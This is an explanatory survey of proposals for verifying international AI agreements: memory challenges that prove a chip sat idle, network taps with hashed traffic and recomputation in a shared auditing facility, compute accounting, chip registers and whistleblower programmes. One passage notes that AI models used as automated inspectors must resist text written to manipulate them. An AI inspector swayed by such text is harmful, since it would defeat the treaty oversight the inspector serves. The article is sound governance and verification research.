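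The post starts with the simpler task of proving that a chip did nothing during a given period. The auditor fills 99 percent of the chip's memory with random data at the start of the period and asks for the data back at the end. If the data comes back unchanged, the chip had almost no memory to work with in between. Filling an H100 would take about 17 minutes at the connection speed the post assumes.

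The post then replaces this large transfer with timed challenges:

1. The auditor sends a number of only 100 bits. The chip expands it, by a deliberately slow calculation, into enough data to fill 99 percent of its memory.
2. The auditor keeps sending new 100-bit numbers. For each one, the chip must combine the number with everything in its memory and return a single bit.
3. A chip that still has all the data can answer quickly. If it has deleted more than a small part to make room for other work, it must repeat the slow calculation and will answer late.
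4. The auditor reports the owner if an answer is wrong or takes more than twice the expected time.

A guess is right half the time, as in the coin-toss proof of 1985, so a chip cannot pass many challenges by guessing.

The scheme also has to prevent the rest of the server from helping the chip. The author thinks the disk is probably too slow to help but calls the case of the CPU "fairly dicey". The protocol does not cover several chips working together, and nobody had tried it on an H100 when the post appeared.

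It also leaves the chip no time to serve customers. For a chip that is allowed to run a model, the post proposes that the auditor fill the memory with encrypted data and supply a scrambled program. This program decrypts a small piece of the data, performs one step of the permitted computation and encrypts the result again, without letting the owner see inside. At the end, the owner returns the memory's contents for the auditor to check.

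The design is meant to catch a forbidden computation with at least 99 percent probability, never report an honest owner, and at most double the time and memory the work needs, apart from a fixed start-up overhead. But the post's scrambling method would slow the work down enormously. The author calls the analysis "very non-rigorous, and plausibly false", and warns that the post probably contains major errors.

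In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) ask whether such measurements can show a verifier how heavily a chip is being used when its owner may have modified the chip or the computer that controls it. They aim only to provide a useful signal of activity, which is much weaker than proof that the chip did nothing else.

The LessWrong author also doubts that the inference-only problem is "very well motivated". If the United States and China want to run a known model during a pause, they could put the chips in a data centre in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together. If they want no AI computing at all, inspectors can measure the data centre's use of power and cooling to check that the chips are off. The author therefore thinks researchers should first find out whether software would be the better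 solution in any real case.

The Greenland plan suits a public model such as Llama 3.3 70B. The two sides would find it harder to agree on the plan if the weights were secret, because the rival's technician would be helping to install the model, or if a government refused to send the chips abroad.

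## Network taps and recomputation between rival states

A government that refuses to send its chips to Greenland could instead let its rival install monitoring equipment in its own data centres. Cankaya described such a system in his June 2026 working paper. The prover is a state colluding with all its companies, and the verifier is a rival state that may try to steal the prover's secrets.

Cankaya has in mind an agreement that covers more than training runs. Countries might have to register every AI system, deploy only approved models (even internally), and prevent their use for forbidden purposes such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. A total FLOP count would be little help in enforcing such rules, so he wants evidence that identifies each pass of data through a model, the hardware it ran on, and when it ran. He also wants monitoring equipment that governments can install around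 their existing chips within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

### Guards, cables and untrusted chips

The system depends on physical security. The prover's AI servers are divided into groups, and each group connects to the outside only through a network link that the verifier monitors. For inference, a group could be as small as a few hundred chips. Guards or cameras record who enters the building and which equipment they touch. The verifier's sensors check for suspicious radio or sound signals and can send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors also examine random samples of the optical parts. The prover may insist that inspection teams include people of different backgrounds who watch one another.

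Guarding the building matters so much because neither side can rely on inspecting the other's chips. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip during manufacture without adding or moving any circuitry, a change that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal. This casts doubt on Baker and colleagues' suggestion that a verifier could scan sampled chips layer by layer. Cankaya treats every chip as untrusted unless the side that relies on it also made it.

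### From a request to a hash

Take a customer who asks an approved model to explain a clause in a rental contract. The model runs in an American data centre, and China is the verifier. The system records the exchange as follows:

1. The request enters a monitored group of servers over its network link, and the answer leaves over the same link.
2. A network tap on the link copies the traffic and hashes it in groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data.
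3. The hashes leave over an optical fibre that splits in two, so both governments receive and store them. Each notes the time of arrival for itself.
4. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent out those hashes and nothing else.
5. The prover keeps the plaintext (the readable traffic), or whatever it needs to regenerate it exactly, and adds an entry to its manifest.

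The tap treats all traffic this way, around the clock. It never interprets the contents, so it can't distinguish the contract answer from a software update or a staff login. Cankaya prefers a tap with fixed circuits and no software, because a device that does so little has few weaknesses to attack. All the complicated work happens later, in a separate facility.

The ICML 2026 paper by Cankaya and colleagues gives a more detailed design for the tap, which they call a Secure Gateway Device. It would sit just behind the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. If traffic stays encrypted inside the building, the device hashes the encrypted version and the prover stores the keys for later. The device also re-sends all traffic in a standard form, so neither side can use the format to pass on extra information.

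Standard traffic must still contain some random numbers for security, and neither government would let the other choose them, so the two generate them jointly. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them digit by digit. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result has a 1 wherever the two differ, which gives 1101. As long as one side chose at random, the other can't influence the outcome. The devices prepare these numbers in advance so the traffic doesn't wait for them.

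### The manifest

Because the tap ignores where messages begin and end, a hash rarely matches a single answer. Cankaya and colleagues illustrate this in the Oxford version of their paper, with 150 packets to a hash and one token to a packet. If another customer's answer of 120 tokens leaves first and the contract answer has 70 tokens, the prover has to record this:

| Hash | Answer | Tokens covered |
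|---|---|---|
| First | Other customer's | 1 to 120 |
| First | Contract | 1 to 30 |
| Second | Contract | 31 to 70 |

The other 110 packets in the second hash contain whatever left the servers next. To show that the contract answer is genuine, the prover must reproduce all 300 packets, including the other customers' text.

The two sides have to agree on how many packets each hash covers. If each packet gets its own hash, a challenge requires very little recomputation, but the number of hashes is enormous. Hashing a month of traffic at a time produces only twelve hashes a year, but a single challenge would mean recomputing a month's work.

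Very small groups also endanger customers' privacy. A one-token packet has only about 200,000 possible contents, few enough for the verifier to work out which one produced the hash. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message. Hashing 100 packets at a time would also solve the problem.

Cankaya suggests that the prover keep two versions of the manifest. The private one contains the tokens and perhaps a fingerprint of the model's activations. The public one gives the verifier only labels for ranges of hashes, such as "prompt completion" or "file download". The verifier can use the labels to choose which kinds of traffic to challenge. It doesn't have to trust the labels, because the auditing facility checks them against the traffic.

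The prover would also need to commit to its private manifest before the verifier picks a sample. Otherwise it could wait for each challenge and then look for a declared workload that fits the traffic.

### Inside the auditing facility

Months later, the verifier draws the second hash at random. The audit takes place in a small isolated facility inside the prover's own data centre, so the customers' text never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. It has these steps:

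1. The verifier sends its challenge into the facility over a one-way link.
2. The prover enters the 150 packets, the manifest entries for them, and the technical details needed for recomputation.
3. Each side's computers hash the packets, compare the result with the stored hash, and reassemble the messages.
4. They run the declared model again on the declared prompt and compare the answer with the recorded one.
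5. They check whether the work broke any rule.
6. If all the computers reach the same verdict, it leaves the facility, and both governments receive it.

If the contract answer passes, the message can contain only the hash that the verifier asked about. If it fails, the message can identify the suspicious data by hash without revealing the contents.

Cankaya wants the recomputed answer to match the original exactly, without the tolerances that most inference checks allow. The prover therefore has to record everything that affects rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests the chips were processing together. Cankaya says only the last of these, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment. With this information, a different kind of computer can imitate the original chip's arithmetic. He has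 written a program that does this for Qwen3 4B, a model about a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but hasn't optimised it for speed.

**Checking the rules.** The computers can compare weights to determine whether the model is on the approved list, but deciding whether the contract question was part of a fraud takes judgement. That judgement would have to be automated, since Cankaya expects millions of checks a day even with sparse sampling. He suggests using AI models as inspectors. In one existing protocol, the AI inspector reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Such inspectors have to withstand text written to manipulate them, which Cankaya lists as an open problem.

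The two governments can update the screening software and apply it to old records, so a prover that knows how to evade today's version must also worry about the one in use three years from now. But discovering a violation late cannot undo a lead that the prover has already gained.

Cankaya recommends at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should use different parts and software so that a single flaw doesn't affect them all. The most trustworthy computers are simple ones, which are too slow to run a large AI model, so each side's secure computer can hand the calculation to an ordinary AI chip that nobody trusts. It gives the chip the prompt and the model but withholds the answer the prover claims to have produced, so that a compromised chip can't simply copy it. The secure computer then compares the chip's answer with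 the prover's.

Nuclear arms control offers precedents for this kind of room. CIVET, a system for checking warheads, analyses radiation readings with software that the two sides developed together, and shows inspectors only a pass or fail result. An AI audit needs far more complicated software, which could contain more hidden flaws.

The facility might fit into three server racks, and it has to be much more secure than the rest of the data centre because the verifier's computers handle the prover's secrets there. At a thousand bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take only 80 seconds. Cankaya accepts that even a few leaked bits could matter.

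Zero-knowledge proofs, Cankaya's fallback, could one day replace the facility. Proving only a sample of answers would reduce the computation required. zkLLM needed 803 seconds for one proof, and at that rate 100 chips could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If all of them were valid, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.03 percent of that day's answers were false. However, these figures are for a model with 13 billion parameters, and nobody has yet built a proof that also reproduces the chips' rounding for a whole answer.

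### How a split signal replaces trust

China supplies the tap, which reads the unencrypted messages of American customers. The Americans need to be sure that only hashes leave the tap, and they can't confirm this by examining its chips.

An optical splitter offers a way out. In its simplest form it consists of two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. It has no electronics to sabotage, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. Cankaya uses splitters to let each side check the other's devices:

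1. The Chinese tap sends out a hash. A splitter gives the Americans a copy, which they compare with their own calculation.
2. The light itself might carry more than the hash. An American gateway therefore receives the signal, converts it to electrical form and sends it on as fresh light.
3. Now the Chinese have to worry that the gateway changed the hash. A second splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the tap, which compares it with what it sent.

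If either device misbehaves, the other side's equipment can detect it. The facility applies the same principle to its results:

| Device | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Verifier | It recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic |
| Gateway for outgoing hashes | Prover | The tap compares the gateway's output with the original |
| Computers in the facility | Each side relies on its own | No verdict leaves unless all of them produce the same one |
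| Splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Both | Both inspect them and can take samples to a laboratory |

The one-way link for challenges works similarly. Only the sending end has a laser, and only the receiving end has a light detector. The prover uses splitters to watch the fibre for light travelling backwards.

A tap that detects interference must also be able to report it. The tap's hashes pass through the prover's building and gateway, so the prover might try to block an alarm. Cankaya suggests that taps sign running summaries of all the hashes they have sent, which would reveal any that went missing. He still lists a secure alarm channel as an open question, and he hasn't settled where the verifier's receiving equipment should go or how to install and power the taps safely.

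### Three ways an audit can fail

Cankaya distinguishes three failures, which have different consequences.

**If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash**, the prover has failed the challenge outright. It knew which hashes the verifier had received and had agreed to keep the corresponding data. As in Shavit's scheme, losing the data in a disk crash doesn't excuse the failure.

**Rerunning the job on the declared model gives a different answer from the recorded one.** The packets match their hash, so the servers did send the recorded answer. The prover may have run a different model or described the job falsely. It may also have logged the wrong software version by mistake, or a chip may have made an error. This result leads to an investigation.

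**The computers in the facility disagree.** No verdict leaves the facility, and the disagreement leads to an investigation. Either side's computer might be faulty or sabotaged, so the failure doesn't by itself implicate the prover. The verifier could also cause a disagreement on purpose to learn a single bit about the data, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on how many such faults they will tolerate. The prover has a motive too, because a computer that disagreed with every unfavourable verdict would prevent any violation from being reported. If the third party's computer repeatedly reaches the same verdict as the verifier's, investigators know to examine the prover's first.

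### When a fault looks like a violation

A mismatch doesn't show what caused it, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. Possible causes he mentions include cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a chip's memory, and screening software that misjudges an unusual case. He also cites the false certainty about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

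Faults are routine at this scale. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's figures for the training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 a day. Most would be crashes rather than wrong answers, but a verifier that treated each one as suspicious would have too many to investigate.

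A verifier can distinguish frequent cheating from ordinary faults by counting mismatches each day. If faults spoil one recomputation in 10,000 and the verifier makes 3,200 challenges a day, an honest prover will have at least one mismatch on 27 percent of days. A prover that also falsifies 0.1 percent of its records will have at least one on 97 percent of days. If the parties investigated every mismatch, an honest prover would face investigations on about 100 days a year. If they investigate only on days with three or more mismatches, the honest prover faces one or two investigations a year, and the dishonest one has a 68 percent chance of triggering one on any given day.

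The higher trigger would do little against a single forbidden job that lasts a few hours, which might cause only one mismatch, or none even if the verifier sampled it. When a prover uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, the recomputation succeeds, and only the screening software can flag the job. Someone would then have to decide whether the software was right, probably by reading the text.

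Deterrence weakens if the prover can explain away the verifier's findings. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a country from a secret breakout. If the country can pass off half of all findings as malfunctions, the verifier has to detect 64 percent of breakouts to deter it equally.

Cankaya wants testing for false alarms before deployment. He also wants the two governments to agree in advance on a procedure that reveals more information at each stage and always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. He leaves the design of that procedure to others and asks what experts on nuclear, chemical and biological inspections would recommend.

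The facility's design suggests some first steps for an investigation. Investigators could first repeat the recomputation, which would rule out a passing error in the auditing computers. They could then run it on the same type of chip that the prover used, and open the neighbouring hashes to see whether the problem continues. A permanently defective chip should produce more mismatches in its own records, and the prover could hand it over for tests. An isolated error that leaves no trace in the hardware is harder to identify. If investigators must always conclude "error" or "malice", they will sometimes have to guess, so the parties might prefer to record such cases as unexplained and count how many each side accumulates.

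### What the prover has to store

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for a data centre with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation. Each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second, and each token leaves in its own message of about 200 bytes, most of it packaging. The prover has to keep the packaging as well, because the hash covers it. In a year this comes to

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes,

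or 1,260 petabytes of plaintext. With a separate 32-byte hash for every message, the hashes take up another 200 petabytes.

Storing the plaintext takes 45,000 disks of 28 terabytes each, which cost about €22.5 million at €500 per disk. The chips alone would cost around $3 billion at $30,000 each, so the disks add less than 1 percent. The estimate leaves out electricity, replacement disks and the servers that hold the disks. It also assumes a single copy, which would be reckless for a prover that fails the audit if it loses a record. A second copy would double the cost of the disks, and an agreement that required ten years of records would multiply it by ten.

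These amounts are still small compared with the cost of the chips, and Cankaya and colleagues deliberately assumed very wasteful storage. Hashing 100 packets at a time would cut the hashes from 200 petabytes to two. The prover could also store only the tokens and rebuild the packaging when needed, which might shrink the plaintext by a factor of 50 if each token takes four bytes.

The figures cover inference only. During training, the chips constantly exchange weight updates over much faster internal networks. To monitor a training run, the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the internal links. These links carry so much data that Cankaya thinks the taps could probably record only random samples.

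### Asking a server what is in its memory

A tap records what enters and leaves a group of servers, but not what the servers hold in memory. Cankaya therefore offers memory challenges as an optional second source of evidence. In one version, a device requests a random piece of the data that the prover says is in a server's memory, and times the reply. A server can read its own memory in about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds. Fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds, about ten times the timing noise on well-tuned equipment. Nobody had demonstrated such a test between neighbouring servers when Cankaya wrote.

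In the other version, the verifier fills the server's memory with random data, as in the LessWrong proposal for idle chips, and then asks for samples of that data. The prover can reload its approved models afterwards. This would disrupt secret training because each wipe would destroy the changing weights that a model in training has to keep in memory. The test works only if the server can't use another machine's memory, so the verifier has to time the server's replies or disconnect it from other machines during the wipe.

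Cankaya expects that filling the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their built-in disks would take hours. In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Without disks in the racks, the time might fall to about 43 minutes. A weekly 24-hour wipe would take up a seventh of the rack's working time, compared with 0.4 percent for a 43-minute wipe.

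The equipment may be expensive too. If the verifier only needs to distinguish one large group of servers from another, a slightly modified network tap might be enough. If it needs to tell individual servers apart, the verifier might need a separate device for each one.

### Parts that exist and parts that don't

Cankaya and colleagues describe their proposal as "conceptual for now". Many of its components are ordinary products, but nobody has combined them into a working system:

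| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Optical splitters and one-way links | On sale |
| Taps that record traffic | In use; the German stock exchange has 60 devices for this |
| Hashing at network speed | Published chip designs, but no product known to Cankaya |
| Device that standardises traffic | Researchers built one from a programmable switch; nobody has built the fixed-circuit version |
| Complete tap that both sides can check | Design only |
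| Auditing facility for AI | Design only, with simpler nuclear precedents |
| Exact recomputation on other hardware | Unoptimised program for a small model |
| Memory wiping | First tests |

Cankaya and colleagues' evidence for the gateway includes a Python simulation that processed about 39 million bits a second. The data centre in their storage estimate sends out 320 billion, about 8,000 times as many. They expect purpose-built hardware to close this gap, and note that one of Google's ordinary servers has handled 37 billion bits a second. That makes the speed believable, but is little evidence of how well the device would withstand attacks by a hostile state. They want security specialists to attack it before anyone relies on it. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

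Interest in building such a system is growing, but from a very low level. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed verification for future AI treaties. They mostly agreed on what a first version should do, and were still planning small demonstrations of taps and auditing facilities. The participants found hardly anyone in mainland China working on AI verification for treaties, which is a serious obstacle for a design that requires each government to supply its own taps, computers and inspectors.

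### What the taps leave out

The gateway is meant to stop the prover from getting a secret job's results out unnoticed, but it doesn't stop the job from running. Cankaya and colleagues concede that a job with a very small result might still succeed. They don't limit what the prover can send into the data centre, and they leave the building's security, the recomputation and the rules themselves to others. They regard the remaining variation in AI answers as the largest gap in the control of outgoing traffic, which is why exact recomputation matters so much. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released software that makes a large model's calculations exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. If other developers can do the same, much of this gap could close.

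Cankaya posted his working paper on LessWrong for comment. One reader objected that the two governments would need a chip-tracking system they both trust. Otherwise, a state that colludes with its companies could build a data centre the verifier doesn't know about, where no tap would record the traffic. Cankaya agreed that this is a very important problem that has to be solved first, but he left it out of his paper because he expects the solution to be more political than technical.

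## Showing that no computing was left undeclared

A prover whose declared work has passed every check still has to show that it did no other work. Baker and colleagues build their framework around this problem. Under it, owners of large clusters and the companies that use them would confidentially declare which clusters they have and what they ran on them. A cluster is large if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, and a job is large if it would keep that many chips busy for several months.

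### Four claims to check

The verifier checks four claims:

1. Accuracy: the declared jobs ran as the prover described them.
2. Compliance: those jobs kept to the rules.
3. Accounting: the declared clusters did no other large job.
4. No hidden clusters: the prover has declared every large cluster it has.

Together these claims cover every way to run a forbidden job. Suppose a state trains a banned model on 5,000 chips for three months. If it declares the job but describes it falsely, the accuracy check should detect this. If it describes the job truthfully, the compliance check should reveal the breach. If it doesn't declare the job, it must have used either a declared cluster, where the accounting should show a shortfall, or a hidden one. If all four claims are true, no large forbidden job can exist. In practice the verifier has only some confidence in each claim, so it can't be certain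 of the conclusion.

A prover that wants to cheat can choose which check to face. Suppose the accuracy check detects 95 percent of violations, the compliance check 90 percent, the accounting 80 percent and the search for hidden clusters 20 percent. The prover will build a hidden cluster, and the whole system then has a 20 percent chance of detecting it. That is below the 32 percent needed to deter a breakout in Gan's example, and improving the other three checks would not raise it. (The rule is approximate. A hidden cluster might cost so much that the prover prefers a riskier but cheaper method.)

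The prover can also split a violation between declared and hidden clusters. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, it might secretly do 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on each group, so that neither part exceeds the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold each time the framework divides a claim in two, which gives each of the four checks a threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the limit. Any violation totaling more than 10²⁵ FLOP must then exceed the threshold of at least one check.

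Some rules need fewer checks. For a cap on how many chips a state may own, the verifier only has to look for hidden clusters, since it doesn't matter what the chips do. A company that promises its customers a particular model only has to show that its answers came from that model.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting compares the time that a cluster's chips had available with the time that the declared jobs would have taken. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 H100s. In a 30-day month, or 720 hours, it offers 7.2 million chip-hours. The owner declares training jobs that total 1.23 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the verifier has confirmed that the declaration is accurate. It converts this work into time:

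chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation).

An H100 can perform about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at its peak. At 50 percent utilisation, the declared jobs would take 6.9 million chip-hours, so 0.3 million remain unexplained.

The remaining 0.3 million chip-hours are about 4 percent of the total, or the work of 417 chips running all month. In that month, those chips could perform 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than it took to train GPT-3, but they would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If the verifier's figures could be wrong by 5 percent of the total, or 0.36 million chip-hours, the true remainder could be anything from zero to 0.66 million.

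The same percentages are much more worrying for a bigger owner. With a million chips, 4 percent is about 30 million chip-hours a month, more than the roughly 21 million needed to train Llama 3.1 405B at the same utilisation. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP within the month, the verifier would have to explain more than 99 percent of the chips' time.

Everything also depends on the utilisation figure, which the owner knows best. For the cluster of 10,000 chips:

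| Utilisation the owner really achieved | Chip-hours the declared jobs took | Chip-hours left over |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 7.2 million | none |
| 50% | 6.9 million | 0.3 million |
| 55% | 6.3 million | 0.9 million |

If a verifier assumes that chips ran at 50 percent utilization when they actually ran at 48 percent, 0.3 million hours will seem to be missing, even though an honest owner used them all for declared work. An owner whose chips secretly reached 55 percent could hide three times as many hours.

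Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume a high but achievable utilisation, based on similar jobs elsewhere and on models of the hardware. Cheaters would then gain little by understating their efficiency, but honest owners with slower software would more often declare less computing than the verifier expects. The verifier could offer them technical help, although between rival states that would mean giving technology to a competitor.

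Serving customers is harder to account for than training. Eight H100s running Llama 3.3 70B might use only 14 percent of their arithmetic capacity. If a more efficient operator could reach 20 percent, the verifier could not account for 30 percent of an honest provider's time. Some providers also deliberately give up efficiency to answer each customer faster.

The owner may say that the missing chips were idle. Chips do sit idle between jobs and after faults. An electricity meter can support the claim, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. If the meters in the example show 0.2 million idle chip-hours, only 0.1 million are left to explain.

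### Power and other sensors

The verifier can also use power readings to estimate how much computing the chips did, by multiplying the energy they used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. This rate varies with the number format and the chip's clock speed, temperature, and time spent waiting for data from memory. When Meta trained Llama 3, it noticed that throughput changed by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. In the example, a 2 percent error would be 144,000 chip-hours, about half of the unexplained remainder.

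Honest training can also involve repeated calculations, because recomputing an intermediate result is often faster than storing it. Running each token forward through the model twice raises the usual count of six operations per parameter to eight. A verifier that allows for no repetition would suspect an honest trainer that does this of doing a third more work than it declared. If the verifier allows for full repetition, an owner that repeats nothing could use a quarter of the allowed operations for undeclared work. The agreement could instead limit how much repetition is acceptable, though this would make training somewhat less efficient.

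The location of the meters also matters. At 700 watts a chip, the cluster of 10,000 uses about 5,000 megawatt-hours in a month, and the missing 0.3 million chip-hours would use 210. A meter on the whole building also measures electricity used by cooling and other equipment. If the verifier can't tell whether these add 20 or 25 percent, its estimate of the chips' electricity use is uncertain by about 250 megawatt-hours, more than the missing work would use. Metering each eight-chip server separately would avoid most of this error but require 1,250 meters. Metering every AI chip in the world individually would require millions of devices, all protected against tampering.

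A verifier could also compare patterns instead of estimating operations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector measure a chip's power draw while reading the code it runs. After that, the inspector would only need to check that the power readings stay close to this baseline. The method is weak without access to the code, because a state could accept slower training in order to disguise it. Baker and colleagues think that even with a baseline, an owner might be able to run extra work without departing from the expected pattern, and they want researchers to test this.

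To enforce a rule against large training runs, the verifier may not need an explanation for every hour of computing. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting communication between chips, with fast links inside groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow links between groups. The slow links can carry answers to customers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. At half its peak speed, a group of 128 H100s performs about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP a month and would need about five years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspections and cameras could be used to check the cables without revealing any code. The limit would hamper legitimate services that send images or video, and would not prevent forbidden uses of a finished model.

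### Repeated jobs and other kinds of work

Recomputation can confirm that a job gives the declared result, but not how often the owner ran it. An owner that ran a job nine times and declared ten runs could use the time declared for the tenth run for undeclared work, and every rerun would still match the declared result. The verifier can look for near-identical declarations and expect owners to save results they will need again instead of repeating the job. Needless operations in code are harder to deal with, because someone has to inspect the code and judge which operations served a purpose.

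For non-AI work, such as a physics simulation, the verifier can often rerun part of the job from a saved state, as it would with training. If the work isn't sensitive, the owner can simply show it to the verifier. The verifier can also check whether the claim is plausible. It would have reason to doubt an AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, an example from Baker and colleagues.

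Workload certificates and network taps could also do some of this accounting, since both record what the chips did. But all these methods apply only to clusters the verifier can monitor.

### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would look for hidden clusters by searching for missing chips rather than secret buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres. Only a small share are likely to hold AI chips, which are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. Several small sites could also train one model together. But new advanced chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, and these depend on a few specialised machines that governments can also track.

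A chip register works like stock control. Chip plants report what they make, buyers and sellers report each transfer, and owners report where their chips are and which ones they have scrapped. Suppose the plants made one million chips in a year. If owners report 985,000 in data centres and 10,000 scrapped, 5,000 are missing, and the last registered owner of each has to account for it.

Inspectors match the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the register, as in Shavit's scheme. Cameras and guarded exits can show whether chips leave between visits. As a precedent, the START treaty included continuous monitoring at the perimeter and gates of certain sites. Inspectors could also examine a data centre during construction, as the IAEA does with nuclear facilities, to check for concealed rooms.

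Chips already in use are the main difficulty here too. A register that covered 99 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would miss about 200,000. If these were as fast as H100s and worked together at half their peak speed, they could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in under five days. Even if every new chip were registered, it would take more than a year for new chips to make up most of the world's stock.

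The parties must also decide what counts as an AI chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that a hundred high-end gaming processors have about as much computing power as 33 H100s. A register that included gaming processors would have to cover chips in people's homes, so Baker and colleagues exclude small collections of chips from their framework.

### Why the prover's own records can't settle it

Suppose a state keeps perfect records for its 40 declared data centres, with every hash matching and every chip-hour explained. The records would look the same if the state had an undeclared 41st data centre, so they can't show that there isn't one.

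Factory records are better evidence if the factory is independent of the prover. If the state controls its own chipmaker, the production figures are just another declaration by the prover. Scher and Thiergart therefore want inspectors and cameras inside the plants, and interviews with the staff.

A prover can still make its claim more believable by giving others a real chance to disprove it. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a hidden cluster exists. It then carries out a search that would find such a cluster 80 percent of the time, and finds nothing. The chance that one exists falls to

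(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 percent.

After a search with a 20 percent chance of success, it would fall only to 8 percent. A state that refuses access to suspicious sites keeps the search weak and so does little to reassure anyone.

Satellites can detect the construction of data centres and power lines, which can help direct the search, but they are unlikely to show which buildings hold AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think looking for the buildings may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. The chips at such a site would draw about 35 megawatts before cooling. Ten sites with 5,000 chips each would be much harder to find.

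Financial audits and suppliers' records can expose purchases that don't match the declared buildings. None of these sources is reliable alone, but avoiding one can create evidence for another. A state that builds somewhere unusual to escape satellites may have to hire one of the few companies able to do the work, whose employees would then know about it.

### People who know

Frontier AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers' employees, who might know about a hidden site without knowing what it was for.

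If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With 20 people it would be 18 percent. But real employees aren't independent. A government could lower everyone's chance of reporting at once by choosing loyal staff, watching them closely and telling each of them very little. Automation also makes secrets easier to keep, because a project that needs fewer engineers has fewer people who could expose it.

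A whistleblower programme is meant to raise these chances. An ordinary hotline may be useless to someone whose employer or government monitors every computer and phone. The agreement could therefore require relevant employees to visit an office secured by the verifier, each for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell from the visits who had reported something. There they could read the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work. An engineer who spent March training a model on a cluster would recognise a violation if the declaration lists that cluster as idle in March, even if nobody had told her that the work was secret.

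Financial rewards can also encourage whistleblowers. The SEC, the American financial regulator, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, and its awards range from 10 to 30 percent of the fines that their information leads to. An AI programme could discourage invented reports by paying only for those that investigators confirm.

Interviews may also catch people who don't intend to reveal anything. A group can agree on a false story, but its members may contradict one another when inspectors question them separately. Baker and colleagues note that reliable lie detectors would make interviews much stronger, but advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

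Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared computing without the prover's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own work. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence to other countries without exposing a source.

The three studies disagree about how reliable such evidence is. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three separate layers, each of which might cover all four checks, but they acknowledge that the layers' reliability is unclear. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider personnel evidence too unreliable to support an agreement by itself. They consider intelligence crucial for finding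 undeclared sites but doubt that it could track every computation in a rival's data centres.

Even unreliable evidence is valuable if it strengthens the weakest check. In the earlier example, the search for hidden clusters had a 20 percent chance of success. An independent whistleblower programme with a 30 percent chance of exposing the same cluster would raise the combined chance of detection to 44 percent, enough to deter the country in Gan's example.

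### Who answers for a violation

Suppose a company rents 3,000 chips from a cloud provider in another country. It declares that it is using them to serve customers but trains a banned model for three months. The provider may have known nothing or may have helped. Its government could have ordered the project.

Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to work out who was involved. A cloud provider or host government should notice a violation on its own chips or territory sooner than an international verifier would. If it had a duty to report what it noticed, its silence would count as evidence:

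| What the verifier finds | Who comes under suspicion |
|---|---|
| The provider reported the customer, and its government passed the report on | The customer |
| The provider had signs of the violation but didn't report them | The customer and the provider |
| The provider reported the customer, but its government withheld the report | The customer and the government |

To be fair, the duty has to match what each party can see. A provider knows how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how much power they drew. If the customer encrypts its work, the provider may be unable to tell one model from another. An agreement could require the provider to report measurable signs by a set deadline, such as a power pattern that looks like training when the customer has declared inference.

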